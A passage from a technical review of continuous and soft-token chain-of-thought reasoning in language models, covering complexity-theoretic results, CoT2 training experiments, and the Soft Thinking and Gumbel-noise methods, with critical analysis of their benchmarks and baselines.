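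The hidden-state model must be wider to do this. Its vector has a separate place for every node, and its feed-forward network contains the operations for all of them, so its parameter count grows with the size of the graph. The discrete model can reuse the same small network at each step.

These constructions don't rule out a faster discrete CoT. To do that, Xu and Sato use threshold circuits, whose gates can check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. The class TC^k contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth proportional to (log n)^k, where n is the input size. For a million inputs, log₂ n is about 20, so k = 2 means a depth on the order of 400.

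They prove that hidden-state reasoning with (log n)^k iterations solves exactly the problems in TC^k, while discrete CoT with the same number of steps stays within TC^(k−1). If each discrete token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of log₂ n tokens can take only n different forms, so a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and replace that whole block of steps. A hidden-state thought may contain polynomially many bits, which allows exponentially many possible chains, too many to check this way. The capacity argument applies here because the discrete model is limited by its small vocabulary.

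The result separates the two methods only if TC^(k−1) and TC^k are different classes, which nobody has proved. It also concerns only speed. With polynomially many steps, discrete CoT can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### The experiments, and what a step costs

Xu and Sato tested the prediction on four tasks, including arithmetic modulo 3 and edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string into another. They used looped transformers because these were easier to train than Coconut, so the results provide little direct evidence about soft tokens. The percentages below are accuracies.

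| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 CoT steps | 64 CoT steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Multiplying permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On arithmetic, four loops scored 17 points higher than 64 written steps, even though the discrete model was apparently given problems half as large. On the other tasks, discrete CoT matched or outscored the looped model once it had enough steps, though its edit distance problems were again apparently smaller.

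Some of these differences come from training. Xu and Sato trained the shorter discrete chains in two ways and reported the better result. For permutations with 32 steps, training on steps selected evenly from the full solution scored 0.8%, while gradually removing written steps during training scored 100% with the same model size. A low score for discrete CoT therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the expressive power to solve a problem.

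A loop also takes much more computation than a written step. A looped transformer recomputes every position in every loop, while a discrete model stores the intermediate vectors of earlier positions and computes only one new position per step. The connectivity problems had 32 nodes and about 26 edges, so the input was roughly 60 tokens long. The looped model reached 99.0% accuracy with six loops, which process about 360 positions. A discrete model that reads the same input and writes 64 tokens processes about 125. If the layers are the same size, the looped model does nearly three times as much arithmetic.

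Xu and Sato defend using the number of steps to measure latency. Generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle while it fetches stored vectors from memory, whereas a loop over the whole input keeps the chip busy. They conclude that one loop takes about as long as generating one token. That is plausible for short inputs, but a loop over a 100,000-token prompt would take far longer.

Coconut avoids this problem because each of its steps also adds only one position. Comparing D continuous steps with n² discrete ones is fair if both models have the same width, but the continuous construction needs a vector that grows with the number of nodes, so each step takes more computation. Step counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a user waits on parallel hardware, but not to the total computation.

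### Counting by drawing at random

Xu and Sato argue that discrete CoT has the advantage on some problems because it makes random choices as it reasons. Their main example is approximate counting, where the task might be to estimate how many combinations of values make a formula true. Suppose the formula is true when x and y are both true, or when z is true. It has only eight combinations to check, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰.

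Drawing combinations at random and counting how many work is impractical when solutions are rare. Karp and Luby's better method starts from the separate conditions. Here "x and y" holds in two combinations and "z" in four, six in total, but the combination in which all three are true is listed twice. The method picks one of the six listings at random and accepts it unless it is the second listing of that combination. On average it accepts five in six draws, and 5/6 × 6 = 5, the correct count. The accepted share is never smaller than one divided by the number of conditions, so a moderate number of draws gives a good estimate even for long formulas.

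A counting problem has a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) if a randomised method can get within any chosen percentage of the answer, with high probability, in polynomial time. If a method can do this without randomness, the problem has an FPTAS. The formula problem has an FPRAS, but no one has found an FPTAS for it.

Discrete CoT can use each sampled token as a coin toss, so it can carry out any randomised polynomial-time method. Hidden-state reasoning is deterministic until it produces an answer, so an ordinary deterministic program could simulate it. If hidden-state reasoning could approximate every count that discrete CoT can, every problem with an FPRAS would also have an FPTAS. Xu and Sato assume that some problems have an FPRAS but no FPTAS, and under that assumption discrete CoT can approximate some counts that hidden-state reasoning cannot.

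The same limit applies to drawing solutions at random, even when the model may sample the tokens of its answer. In the example, x is true in three of the five solutions, so a model that writes a uniformly random solution must first write "x is true" with probability 3/5. Getting each probability right requires the same kind of counting. In the experiments on colouring graphs, discrete CoT sampled colourings more uniformly than the looped model, which concentrated on a smaller set.

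### Do the assumptions hold up?

The large complexity results of autumn 2026 leave both assumptions open. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, so algebraic circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Those circuits add and multiply numbers, and the result doesn't separate levels of threshold-circuit depth.

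According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October counts the solutions of certain logical formulas exactly, and runs faster than exponential time but much more slowly than polynomial time. It is therefore not an FPTAS, which has to run in polynomial time.

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the closest result, a proof that randomness adds nothing to what a computer can decide when its memory is proportional to the logarithm of the input size. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since posted a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Xu and Sato's assumption concerns polynomial time, where a computer may use far more memory.

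Xu and Sato call their assumption standard, but it was already less secure than the one about circuit depth. It conflicts with many complexity theorists' expectation that deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones in polynomial time too. If they can, including on problems that only require an answer for clear cases, an FPTAS follows. A program could test whether the count is clearly above or clearly below some threshold, then halve the remaining range and test again. A randomised scheme can perform each test, so if the expectation holds, a deterministic algorithm could as well.

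Their paper's comparison of depth and size also allows a different model for each input size, while its comparison of counting requires one model to handle all sizes. If the counting comparison allowed a different model for each size too, the advantage of sampling would disappear. For inputs of n bits, a randomised method can repeat itself until its chance of failure is below 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are only 2ⁿ inputs, at least one list of coin tosses works for all of them, and a model built for that input size could store the list in its parameters.

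### Can noisy soft tokens sample too?

The proof against hidden-state reasoning requires every step to be deterministic, so it doesn't cover methods that add randomness to continuous tokens. Multi-token sampling, which averages the embeddings of K sampled tokens, is clearly outside the proof when K = 1, because it is then the same as discrete CoT. As K grows, the average still varies from run to run, but the possible averages lie closer together, and a model with limited precision may eventually be unable to distinguish them.

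The kind of noise that Butt and colleagues add could also supply the randomness. If the model can detect whether the noise in one coordinate is positive or negative, it can use the sign as a fair coin toss. The same noise disturbs the coordinates that store the calculation so far, but a thresholding step like the one in Zhu and colleagues' construction could clean those up if the stored values are far enough apart. So in principle, a noisy continuous model should be able to run the same randomised methods as discrete CoT, though this argument assumes a suitable construction and doesn't prove anything about existing soft-token models.

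A trained model would still have to learn to use the noise to make random choices, and its training may have taught it to ignore noise. Xu and Sato's experiments don't test this, because their looped models reason without noise. A simpler remedy would be to let the model write a few random digits in ordinary tokens before it switches to continuous ones. It could then use those digits to seed a pseudorandom generator, as computer programs do when they estimate a quantity by sampling.

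## Do small models trained on superpositions beat discrete reasoning?

Training may not find suitable parameters even when they provably exist. Gozeten and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on three search problems. Some models learned to track every line of reasoning at once in soft tokens, while others of the same size learned to write out a single correct line. The soft-token models scored 14 to 25 percentage points higher on all three problems. They also learned from much richer examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from reasoning in soft tokens.

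### Targets that contain several traces

An ordinary model learns from one correct token at each step. CoT2 learns from a set of probabilities instead. To produce them, a program lists the possible traces for a problem, scores each one by how it ends, and keeps the best B. The target for a state g at step t is the share of those traces that are at g:

α*ₜ(g) = (number of kept traces at g after step t) / B

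At the last step, the target puts all the probability on the right answer.

In MNNS, the score is the final total's distance from zero. The list 7, 4, 2, 1 has 16 possible traces, and its best total is 7 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 0. The totals in each cell below have equal weight.

| Budget | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B = 4 | ±7 | ±3 | ±1 | 0 |
| B = 8 | ±7 | ±3 | ±1, ±5 | 0 |
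| B = 16 | ±7 | ±3, ±11 | ±1, ±5, ±9, ±13 | 0 |

With B = 1, this is the training for discrete CoT. With B = 16, none of the first three targets requires looking ahead. With B = 8, the model holds fewer totals but must drop 11 and −11 at the second step, which requires looking ahead to the 2 and the 1.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these targets and the model's own probabilities αₜ(g), added up over the steps:

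L = −Σₜ Σ_g α*ₜ(g) log αₜ(g)

Suppose the target is an even split between 7 and −7. The loss for that step is 0.69 if the model also splits its probability evenly, and 1.20 if it puts 90% on one and 10% on the other. Training therefore pushes the model to match the even split rather than favour one value. When the target is a single token, the formula gives the usual next-token loss.

Gozeten and colleagues trained the model with teacher forcing, in which it reads the correct mixture from each earlier step instead of its own. They also tried feeding the model its own soft tokens, either throughout training or from some point onwards. Neither variant beat teacher forcing, even though the model has to run on its own outputs after training.

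Teacher forcing caused the failure on path-star graphs, where the first nodes of the correct path revealed the later ones. With the full budget in MNNS, the earlier mixtures reveal much less, because they contain every possible total and give the right one no extra weight.

### The logic puzzles and the models

The other two problems, ProntoQA and ProsQA, are logic puzzles about invented categories, with statements such as "each yumpus is a lorpus". Saparov and He introduced ProntoQA in 2022, and Hao and colleagues introduced ProsQA along with Coconut. Both are graph reachability problems, with categories as nodes and statements as edges. The model must decide whether a given category can be reached from a starting one in ProntoQA, and which of two categories can be reached in ProsQA. Random guessing would score 50% on either.

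Gozeten and colleagues used questions that take five links to answer. They replaced the English sentences with a vocabulary of 31 special tokens, so the models didn't have to learn English. The CoT2 target at step t is a mixture of all the nodes reachable in t steps, while the discrete model learns the one correct path.

The MNNS experiments mostly used lists of four numbers from 1 to 9. There are only 6,561 such lists, or 495 if order doesn't matter. All orderings of the same numbers went together into either the training data or the test data, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering the answer to a reshuffled list.

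The models have the GPT-2 architecture, with one, two or four layers and embeddings of 16 to 40 numbers. A four-layer model with embeddings of 32 numbers has about 49,000 parameters, while the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters is about 160,000 times larger. Training one of the small models on lists of four numbers took about three hours on a single GPU.

### The results

Gozeten and colleagues compared CoT2 at full budget with discrete CoT, a model that learned to answer immediately, and Coconut, which starts from written steps and replaces them one at a time with hidden-state thoughts. All four methods made the same total number of passes through the training data, but Coconut had to divide its passes among its stages. The percentages are accuracies for models of width 32, with two layers for MNNS and four for the puzzles.

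| Task | No CoT | Discrete CoT | Coconut | CoT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNNS | 68.35 | 84.92 | 92.58 | 98.94 |
| ProsQA | 54.91 | 68.50 | 90.03 | 93.37 |
| ProntoQA | 73.65 | 82.47 | 96.94 | 98.01 |

On MNNS, CoT2 is wrong on about 1 in 100 lists and discrete CoT on about 15. The model that takes no steps is right on 68%, but a rule that answers 0 when the numbers add up to an even sum and 1 when they add up to an odd one would be right on 61% of all possible lists. Changing a number's sign changes the total by an even amount, so the answer is even when the sum is even and odd when the sum is odd.

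Discrete CoT depends heavily on the size of the model. Its accuracies on MNNS were as follows.

| | Width 24 | Width 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 39.76 | 43.50 |
| Two layers | 70.26 | 84.92 |

A second layer nearly doubles the discrete model's accuracy. This fits the explanation that the model can't look ahead well enough when choosing the first sign, since another layer gives it more computation for that choice. CoT2 doesn't need to look ahead, and with one layer it beat the two-layer discrete model at both widths. It also learned faster. A deeper discrete model might well catch up on lists this short, although depth helped less on ProsQA, where Zhu and colleagues' 12-layer discrete model scored only 83%.

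Written steps don't always help the discrete model. For five numbers between 11 and 19, the answer is nearly always the sum of the three smallest minus the sum of the two largest. For example, for 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, it is 36 − 29 = 7. On these lists, a discrete model trained on a single token of the correct trace did better than one trained on all five. On numbers between 5 and 13, where no simple rule like this works, the model trained on the full trace did best and the one trained on a single token did worst.

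Gozeten and colleagues also trained a model with the sine and cosine embeddings from their theoretical construction, and it reached perfect accuracy. The models in the main comparison had to learn their own embeddings.

### Two sets of figures for ProntoQA

For ProntoQA, the paper's reinforcement learning experiments start from different accuracies than those in the main comparison, 75.36% for CoT2 and 59.58% for discrete CoT, although the models have the same number of layers and the same width. For ProsQA, the starting accuracies match the main comparison.

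Gozeten and colleagues kept both sets of figures in the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 and didn't explain the difference. The figures most likely come from two training runs, with only the main comparison using the better one. The learning curves and voting results for ProntoQA seem to come from the weaker run, because the axes of those plots end near 80% and 75%, too low to show 98%.

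CoT2 leads by 15.5 points in one set and 15.8 in the other. But each method's score differs by more than 22 points between the sets, so some unreported detail of the training mattered more than the choice between continuous and discrete reasoning. The 59.58% score is also well below the main comparison's score for a model with no reasoning steps.

### Does a wider vector hold more traces?

If the capacity argument is right, a narrow vector should work better with a small budget and a wide one with a large budget. Gozeten and colleagues tested this on MNNS with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 and widths of 16, 24 and 32. At a width of 16, accuracy was highest with a budget of 8, at 67.42%, and only 55.27% with the full budget of 16. At the larger widths, accuracy rose with the budget, reaching about 99% with budgets of 8 and 16 at a width of 32.

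The results match the prediction. At a width of 16, the two models differ only in their targets, and the model that had to hold more totals did worse, even though its targets required less foresight.

Gozeten and colleagues connect the threshold to their packing bound, which requires the width to grow with the number of tokens in a mixture. However, the bound is too weak to explain a failure at 16 dimensions. Before the last step, a mixture contains at most eight different totals. Specifying eight of the 73 totals between −36 and 36 takes about 34 bits, and ten dimensions could be enough to hold them with a noise tolerance of δ = 0.1.

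The task requires even less than that. The third mixture depends only on the first three numbers, and there are just 165 ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 9 if repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter. Telling 165 mixtures apart takes 7.4 bits, and the bound requires only three dimensions for that.

The narrow model therefore probably struggled to process the mixture rather than to store it. A smaller embedding makes every layer narrower, so the same 16 numbers have to represent the next number in the list and its position as well as the running totals. The output layer then has to turn 16 numbers into equally high scores for up to eight tokens and low scores for all the rest, which the softmax bottleneck may prevent. An experiment that narrowed only the vector the model feeds back, and not the layers, would test storage separately from processing.

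### Checking the mixtures

Soft tokens are easier to inspect than hidden-state thoughts because the model's probabilities show exactly what goes into them. Gozeten and colleagues measured the entropy of these probabilities in a one-layer model of width 32. They used natural logarithms, so the entropy is 0.69 for an even split between two totals and 2.08 for an even split among eight.

They compared the results with the entropy of an even split over all combinations of signs. But different combinations can give the same total, which lowers the entropy. For a list that starts with 3, 3, the second mixture gives half its weight to 0 and a quarter each to 6 and −6. The last column below accounts for this by averaging the entropy of the correct targets over all possible lists.

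| Step | Measured | Even split over signs | Average of correct targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The measured entropy at the third step almost exactly matches the value implied by the targets. It is below 2.08 because it corresponds to about seven equally weighted totals. At the fourth step the entropy drops sharply but not to zero, so the model still spreads some probability over more than one answer in some cases.

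These figures are good evidence that the model keeps several alternatives until the end. But entropy alone can't show that the weight is on the right totals, or that the last step uses them. The list is still in the context, so the model could in principle work out the answer from the list without using the mixture. Ruling this out would require changing the mixture and checking whether the answer changes.

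### One continuous run against many discrete ones

A continuous step takes about as much computation as a discrete one, because averaging the embeddings adds only about as much as the output layer already requires. The fair comparison is therefore between one CoT2 run and one discrete trace of the same length. If the parallelism argument is right, one continuous run can even match many discrete ones.

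On MNNS, Gozeten and colleagues measured pass@k for k from 1 to 14 at four temperatures. The discrete model needed several attempts to approach what CoT2 achieved in one. CoT2 stayed ahead at every k when it was given repeated attempts too. Its attempts can differ only in the final token, because everything before that is deterministic.

This comparison used one-layer models with a width of 24, for which discrete CoT gets only about 40% right on the first attempt. The two-layer model, which gets 85% right, would have needed less help from repeated attempts.

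Guessing can also score well on pass@k when there are few plausible answers. A program that ignores the list and answers first 0 and then 1 has a pass@2 of 61%. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, whereas self-consistency can only count answers, so the MNNS results are weak evidence on whether CoT2 can replace voting.

Pass@k would be meaningless on the logic puzzles, because they have only two possible answers and guessing each one once guarantees a correct answer by the second attempt. Gozeten and colleagues therefore used majority voting (maj@k), with up to 21 votes and ties broken at random. This does test self-consistency. The discrete model again needed several traces to match a single CoT2 run on both ProsQA and ProntoQA.

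The saving could be considerable, since a discrete trace with a 68.5% chance of being right on every ProsQA question would need 15 votes to reach CoT2's 93.4%. But real questions vary in difficulty, and voting lowers accuracy on any question that the model usually gets wrong. If the model always got the same 68.5% of questions right, no number of votes would help.

So on these puzzles, one continuous run replaced a vote over several discrete traces. But those traces came from a model that had learned only single paths, and with a better discrete model, voting would have started from a higher accuracy.

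### The two models had different teachers

For each MNNS list, the discrete model learned from three running totals and the full-budget CoT2 model from up to 14, with each also given an answer. On the puzzles, CoT2 learned which nodes are reachable at every step, while the discrete model saw one path and had to infer why that path was right. Gozeten and colleagues acknowledge the difference when they recommend their method for cases where a search algorithm can supply the denser training signal.

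Coconut partly tests whether CoT2's gain over discrete CoT comes from training on extra traces, because it also reasons in continuous tokens but learns only from the single correct path. It achieved 87% of that gain on ProsQA and 93% on ProntoQA, so the extra traces can't explain that part of the improvement. On MNNS it achieved only 55%, so the extra traces seem to matter most there.

This doesn't prove that Coconut was searching in parallel. Its training in stages may help by itself, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) argues that Coconut's continuous thoughts encourage shortcuts.

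The most informative missing baseline is a discrete model that learns to write out the whole search. For four numbers, it would write up to 14 running totals and then the answer, for a total of 15 tokens, compared with four steps for the models in the experiment. It would have the same information as CoT2 and, like CoT2, wouldn't need foresight. If it also scored 99%, then superposition would make the trace about a quarter as long on this task but wouldn't improve accuracy.

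The written search might not do so well, since Qin and colleagues found that learning from written searches helped small models at Sudoku but hurt them at CountDown. Zhu and colleagues came closest to repeating the CoT2 experiments, using hidden-state thoughts instead of soft tokens, but their discrete models also learned only the correct route.

A second useful baseline would train a discrete model on CoT2's richer targets, which give every reachable total its proper probability, but feed back one sampled total instead of a mixture. This model would often sample a total from which it could no longer reach the right answer.

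The tasks also favour CoT2. Every state is a single token, the number of steps is fixed in advance, and a short program can compute the correct mixture. For MNNS at full budget, the program can give half of each total's weight to the total plus the next number and half to the total minus it, without listing all the traces. Computing the targets therefore takes little computation even for long lists, provided the numbers are small.

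Ordinary mathematical reasoning has none of these properties. A single step of a proof may take dozens of tokens, two valid proofs may differ in length, and no program can list all the reasonable next steps and weight them correctly. Gozeten and colleagues suggest applying superposed targets only to selected segments of a language model's reasoning. Their one experiment with a pretrained model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer and no superposed targets.

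## Do ordinary language models use the whole mixture they are given?

In Soft Thinking, Zhang and colleagues feed soft tokens to existing models without training them, so there are no superposed targets. Each soft token averages the 10 most probable tokens, or 15 for one of the models. Reasoning stops at the end-of-thinking marker, which Cold Stop inserts early if the model stays confident for long enough. Soft Thinking can help only if a model trained solely on single tokens can use a mixture. Most of the evidence suggests that such a model mainly follows the most probable token.

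### A sum over all traces

Zhang and colleagues justify the method as a shortcut for adding up every possible trace. The probability of an answer is a sum over all possible first tokens t: the probability of t times the probability of the answer given t. They replace this sum with a single run on the average embedding,

Σ P(t) P(answer | t) ≈ P(answer | Σ P(t) eₜ)

and repeat the replacement at every later step. If two tokens were plausible at 100 of the steps, the full sum would cover about 10³⁰ traces, while the soft chain takes one run.

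The approximation is exact under the linearity assumption behind the equivalence results for CoT2, which nothing in a transformer's design guarantees.

The reported results were still better than those of ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The first pair of columns below shows average scores on four benchmarks, three in mathematics (MATH500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K) plus GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The second pair shows average scores on three programming benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench).

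| Model | Maths and science, sampled | Maths and science, soft | Coding, sampled | Coding, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84 | 86.32 | 85.70 | 86.18 |
| DeepSeek, 32B | 81.32 | 83.03 | 83.23 | 84.13 |
| DeepSeek, 70B | 81.31 | 82.42 | 83.14 | 83.84 |

Correct solutions were also 12 to 22% shorter on the first group of benchmarks and 16 to 19% shorter on the second.

But the comparison was tilted toward soft tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried four values for each of Cold Stop's two settings and reported the best combination, while the sampled baseline had one fixed setting. AIME 2024 accounts for 1.6 of the 2.5 points that QwQ gained on the first group, and it has only 30 problems. QwQ solved 25 of them (83.33%) with soft tokens, one more than with greedy decoding.

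Much of the gain also depends on Cold Stop. Without it, QwQ with soft tokens scored 73.33% on AIME and 56.98% on LiveCodeBench, below the 76.88% and 62.00% it scored with ordinary sampling. Neither ordinary baseline used this stopping rule, so the results don't separate its effect from that of soft tokens.

The lengths are hard to interpret too, because they cover only correct solutions. Without Cold Stop, correct solutions on AIME were 22% shorter than with sampling, but the model also solved fewer problems. The problems it no longer solved tended to be ones that need long solutions, and leaving those out lowers the average length.

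### Plain soft tokens usually score below sampling

Wu and colleagues tested plain soft tokens on three models with 32 billion parameters each, using Zhang and colleagues' software. The eight benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH500, the easier AMC 2023 competition, GPQA Diamond and the same three programming tests. For the three competitions, they averaged 32 runs per problem. The table gives the average accuracy over all eight benchmarks.

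| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Plain soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 |

(The individual scores for DeepSeek with soft tokens average 71.50, slightly less than the printed 72.13.)

Soft tokens did worse than sampling on every model. Some of the largest gaps were in programming, where soft tokens scored close to greedy decoding. On HumanEval, the DeepSeek model got 97% right with sampling, 87% with greedy decoding and 86% with soft tokens.

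Wu and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two sets of experiments agree fairly well about soft tokens themselves. Wu and colleagues describe only the end-of-thinking marker as a way to stop and don't mention Cold Stop. Their scores for QwQ, 76.67% on AIME 2024 and 57.71% on LiveCodeBench, are close to what Zhang and colleagues got with Cold Stop switched off.

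Other groups mostly found the same. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried plain soft tokens on four models with 27 to 49 billion parameters. Three lost 6 to 12 points on average, and the fourth gained 1.3. *SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) ran Soft Thinking with its recommended settings on four models, and all four scored 1.5 to 7.9 points lower than with sampling. *SeLaR* (Fu and Luo, 2026) retested three of those models, and each again scored lower.

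The exceptions are two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested them in *CoTS*, along with Gemma-4-12B. Soft Thinking scored about two points higher than sampling on the Qwen models and 11.6 points lower on Gemma. The gains may again be due to the stopping rule. With sampling, Qwen3.5-9B got only 89.8% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, less than the much smaller and older Qwen3-1.7B got in Shi and colleagues' tests. One possible explanation is that some of its runs never reached an answer, a problem that a rule for ending the reasoning could fix.

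### Which ingredient does the model follow?

To find out why soft tokens did so badly, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At each step they ran the model on the soft token, on the most probable token in the mixture alone, and on the second most probable token alone, then compared the resulting next-token probabilities.

The output for the soft token was nearly identical to the output for the top token, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the output for the second token was often close to the maximum.

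This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most soft tokens are barely mixtures. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that ordinary models process soft and discrete inputs almost identically, but they point out that the probabilities are sharply peaked at most steps. Suppose the top token has 95% of the weight and the second 5%, and the two lead to completely different continuations. If a model combined the continuations in those proportions, its output would differ from the first by 3% of the maximum divergence and from the second by 85%. A model that used the whole mixture would therefore also show the pattern that Wu and colleagues found at typical steps.

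Their second test removes this problem. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to clearly different outputs and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens, which projects the hidden state at each layer onto the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. At every layer, they counted how many of the five highest-scoring tokens for each input token alone were also among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the mixture.

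Both tokens' shares rose over the first two or three layers, so the model at first represented both continuations. Later layers amplified the first token's modest lead, raising its share to 100% while the second token's share fell. The second share did not reach zero because the two tokens' lists overlap. If the model had combined the outputs 60 to 40, the ten tokens would have included most of both lists.

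Fu and Luo repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with the model's own probabilities. They used 200 steps from AIME 2025 at which the top token was less than twice as probable as the second, and compared lists of ten tokens each. The overlap with the top token's list rose from about 0.45 to 0.73 in the deeper layers, while the overlap with the second token's list stayed around 0.40. Some of that 0.40 probably comes from tokens that the two lists share. The top token dominated less completely than in QwQ.

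An ordinary model can fail on most problems when no token dominates the mixture. Zhang and colleagues gave QwQ an equal average of the top five embeddings at every step, and it solved 7% of the problems on both AIME and LiveCodeBench. But this rule gives 80% of the weight to improbable tokens even when the model is sure of the next word, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an even mixture of two good options.

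### How a soft chain becomes greedy

If the output depends almost entirely on the top token, the next set of probabilities is close to what the model would produce if given only that token. The same happens at each later step, so the chain tends to follow the path of greedy decoding, although the program never picks a token.

In the route-finding example, sampling picks "right" 27% of the time, whereas a model that follows only the most probable token in the mixture always goes left. The difference becomes very large over a long trace. If a trace has 20 forks and the most probable token has a 70% chance at each, sampling picks that token at all 20 forks less than once in a thousand runs.

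Wu and colleagues checked this by writing out the highest-weighted token in each soft token and comparing the resulting text with the greedy trace. They used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The soft chains scored much higher than sampled traces. Their scores fell as the chains got longer, so the lower-weighted tokens do have some influence and gradually move the chain away from the greedy trace.

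Wu and colleagues call this loop the "Greedy Pitfall" and attribute the loss of accuracy to greedy decoding's known tendency to produce generic, repetitive text. That explanation fits the DeepSeek and Skywork models, for which greedy decoding scored six to seven points below sampling. It doesn't fit QwQ, for which greedy decoding scored slightly above sampling and soft tokens scored 2.6 points below greedy. For QwQ, the mixtures themselves must lower accuracy, perhaps because the model wasn't trained on such inputs.

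One possible remedy is to use soft tokens only where the model is unsure. Fu and Luo average the top three tokens when the entropy of their probabilities exceeds a threshold, about one step in ten, and sample ordinary tokens otherwise. On its own, this rule gave Qwen3-8B an average of 75.74% over five benchmarks, compared with 79.68% for sampling and 75.96% for greedy decoding. The greedy explanation predicts this result, because the rule removes the random choice at exactly the steps where it could change the reasoning.

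Fu and Luo therefore add a correction that pushes the average away from the top token, more strongly when the entropy is high. If a step has only two plausible tokens, with weights of 60% and 40%, the correction changes the weights to about 35% and 65%, so the second token now has the larger weight. With the correction, the overlaps in the deeper layers became 0.55 for the top token and 0.60 for the second. Fu and Luo take this as a sign that both lines of reasoning survive. But these figures are averages over 200 steps, so a model that follows the first token at some steps and the second at others could also produce them.

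The corrected method reached 83.56% on Qwen3-8B when the threshold for each benchmark was chosen using the score on that same benchmark. With one threshold for all five benchmarks, its best average was 80.86%, and the mean over the five thresholds tested was 79.56%, about the same as sampling. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the method scored 4.7 to 13 points below sampling on all three models.

### Putting randomness back

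Wu and colleagues' own remedy is to make the weights random. For each token i, they draw a number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, which amounts to computing −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. They add it to the logarithm of the token's probability and apply a softmax with temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The numbers yᵢ are the new weights. Suppose the draws in the route-finding example are 0.1 for "left" and 1.5 for "right". With τ = 0.5, the weights become 31% for "left" and 69% for "right", so the model will probably turn right this time.

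With Gumbel noise, token i gets the largest weight with probability exactly pᵢ, whatever the temperature τ. If the model follows the token with the largest weight, the noisy chain makes nearly the same random choices as ordinary sampling. As τ approaches zero, that token's weight approaches 100% and the method becomes ordinary sampling.

They also tried drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of weights that add up to one. Its mean is the model's own probabilities, and a number γ determines how closely the draws cluster around that mean. The average accuracies with their chosen settings, τ = 0.5 and γ = 4, were as follows.

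| Model | Sampled | Soft with Dirichlet noise | Soft with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32B | 78.50 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 81.39 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 83.12 | 83.41 |

Two of the printed Gumbel averages are too low. The individual scores average 83.63 for QwQ and 84.62 for Skywork, so the gains over sampling are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 points.

Randomness accounts for most of the improvement of soft tokens with Gumbel noise over plain soft tokens. Ordinary sampling, which is random but not soft, achieves 64 to 87% of that improvement, so softness could explain at most the remaining 13 to 36%.

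Dirichlet sampling with γ = 4 leaves the chain partly greedy, which helps explain its results. In the route-finding example, "right" has a probability of 27% but gets the largest weight only about 15% of the time. A smaller γ would correct this, but it would put nearly all the weight on one token in most draws. Wu and colleagues measured randomness and softness and found that only Gumbel noise gave mixtures with both.

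Even the Gumbel mixtures are not very soft. When two tokens are equally probable and τ = 0.5, one of them receives at least 90% of the weight in half of all draws.

It is doubtful that the last point or so of the gain comes from softness. Wu and colleagues tried seven values of τ but kept sampling at a temperature of 0.6. However, they used the same τ for every model and benchmark, which limits how much the choice could have helped. About half of the gain on QwQ comes from GPQA Diamond, where the score rose from 62.63% to 67.67%, or ten more correct answers out of 198. A single run on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Still, the Gumbel scores were higher on 22 of the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, which is more consistent than luck alone would suggest.

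### Keeping the sampled token in the mixture

Several other methods sample a token in the usual way and then blend in a little of the mixture. Mixture of Inputs, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in the same month as Soft Thinking, treats the model's probabilities as a prior belief and the sampled token as an observation. The weight of token i is

wᵢ = (H pᵢ + (β + 1 − H) yᵢ) / (β + 1)

Here yᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, β is a setting, and H is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The probabilities contribute a share of H/(β + 1).

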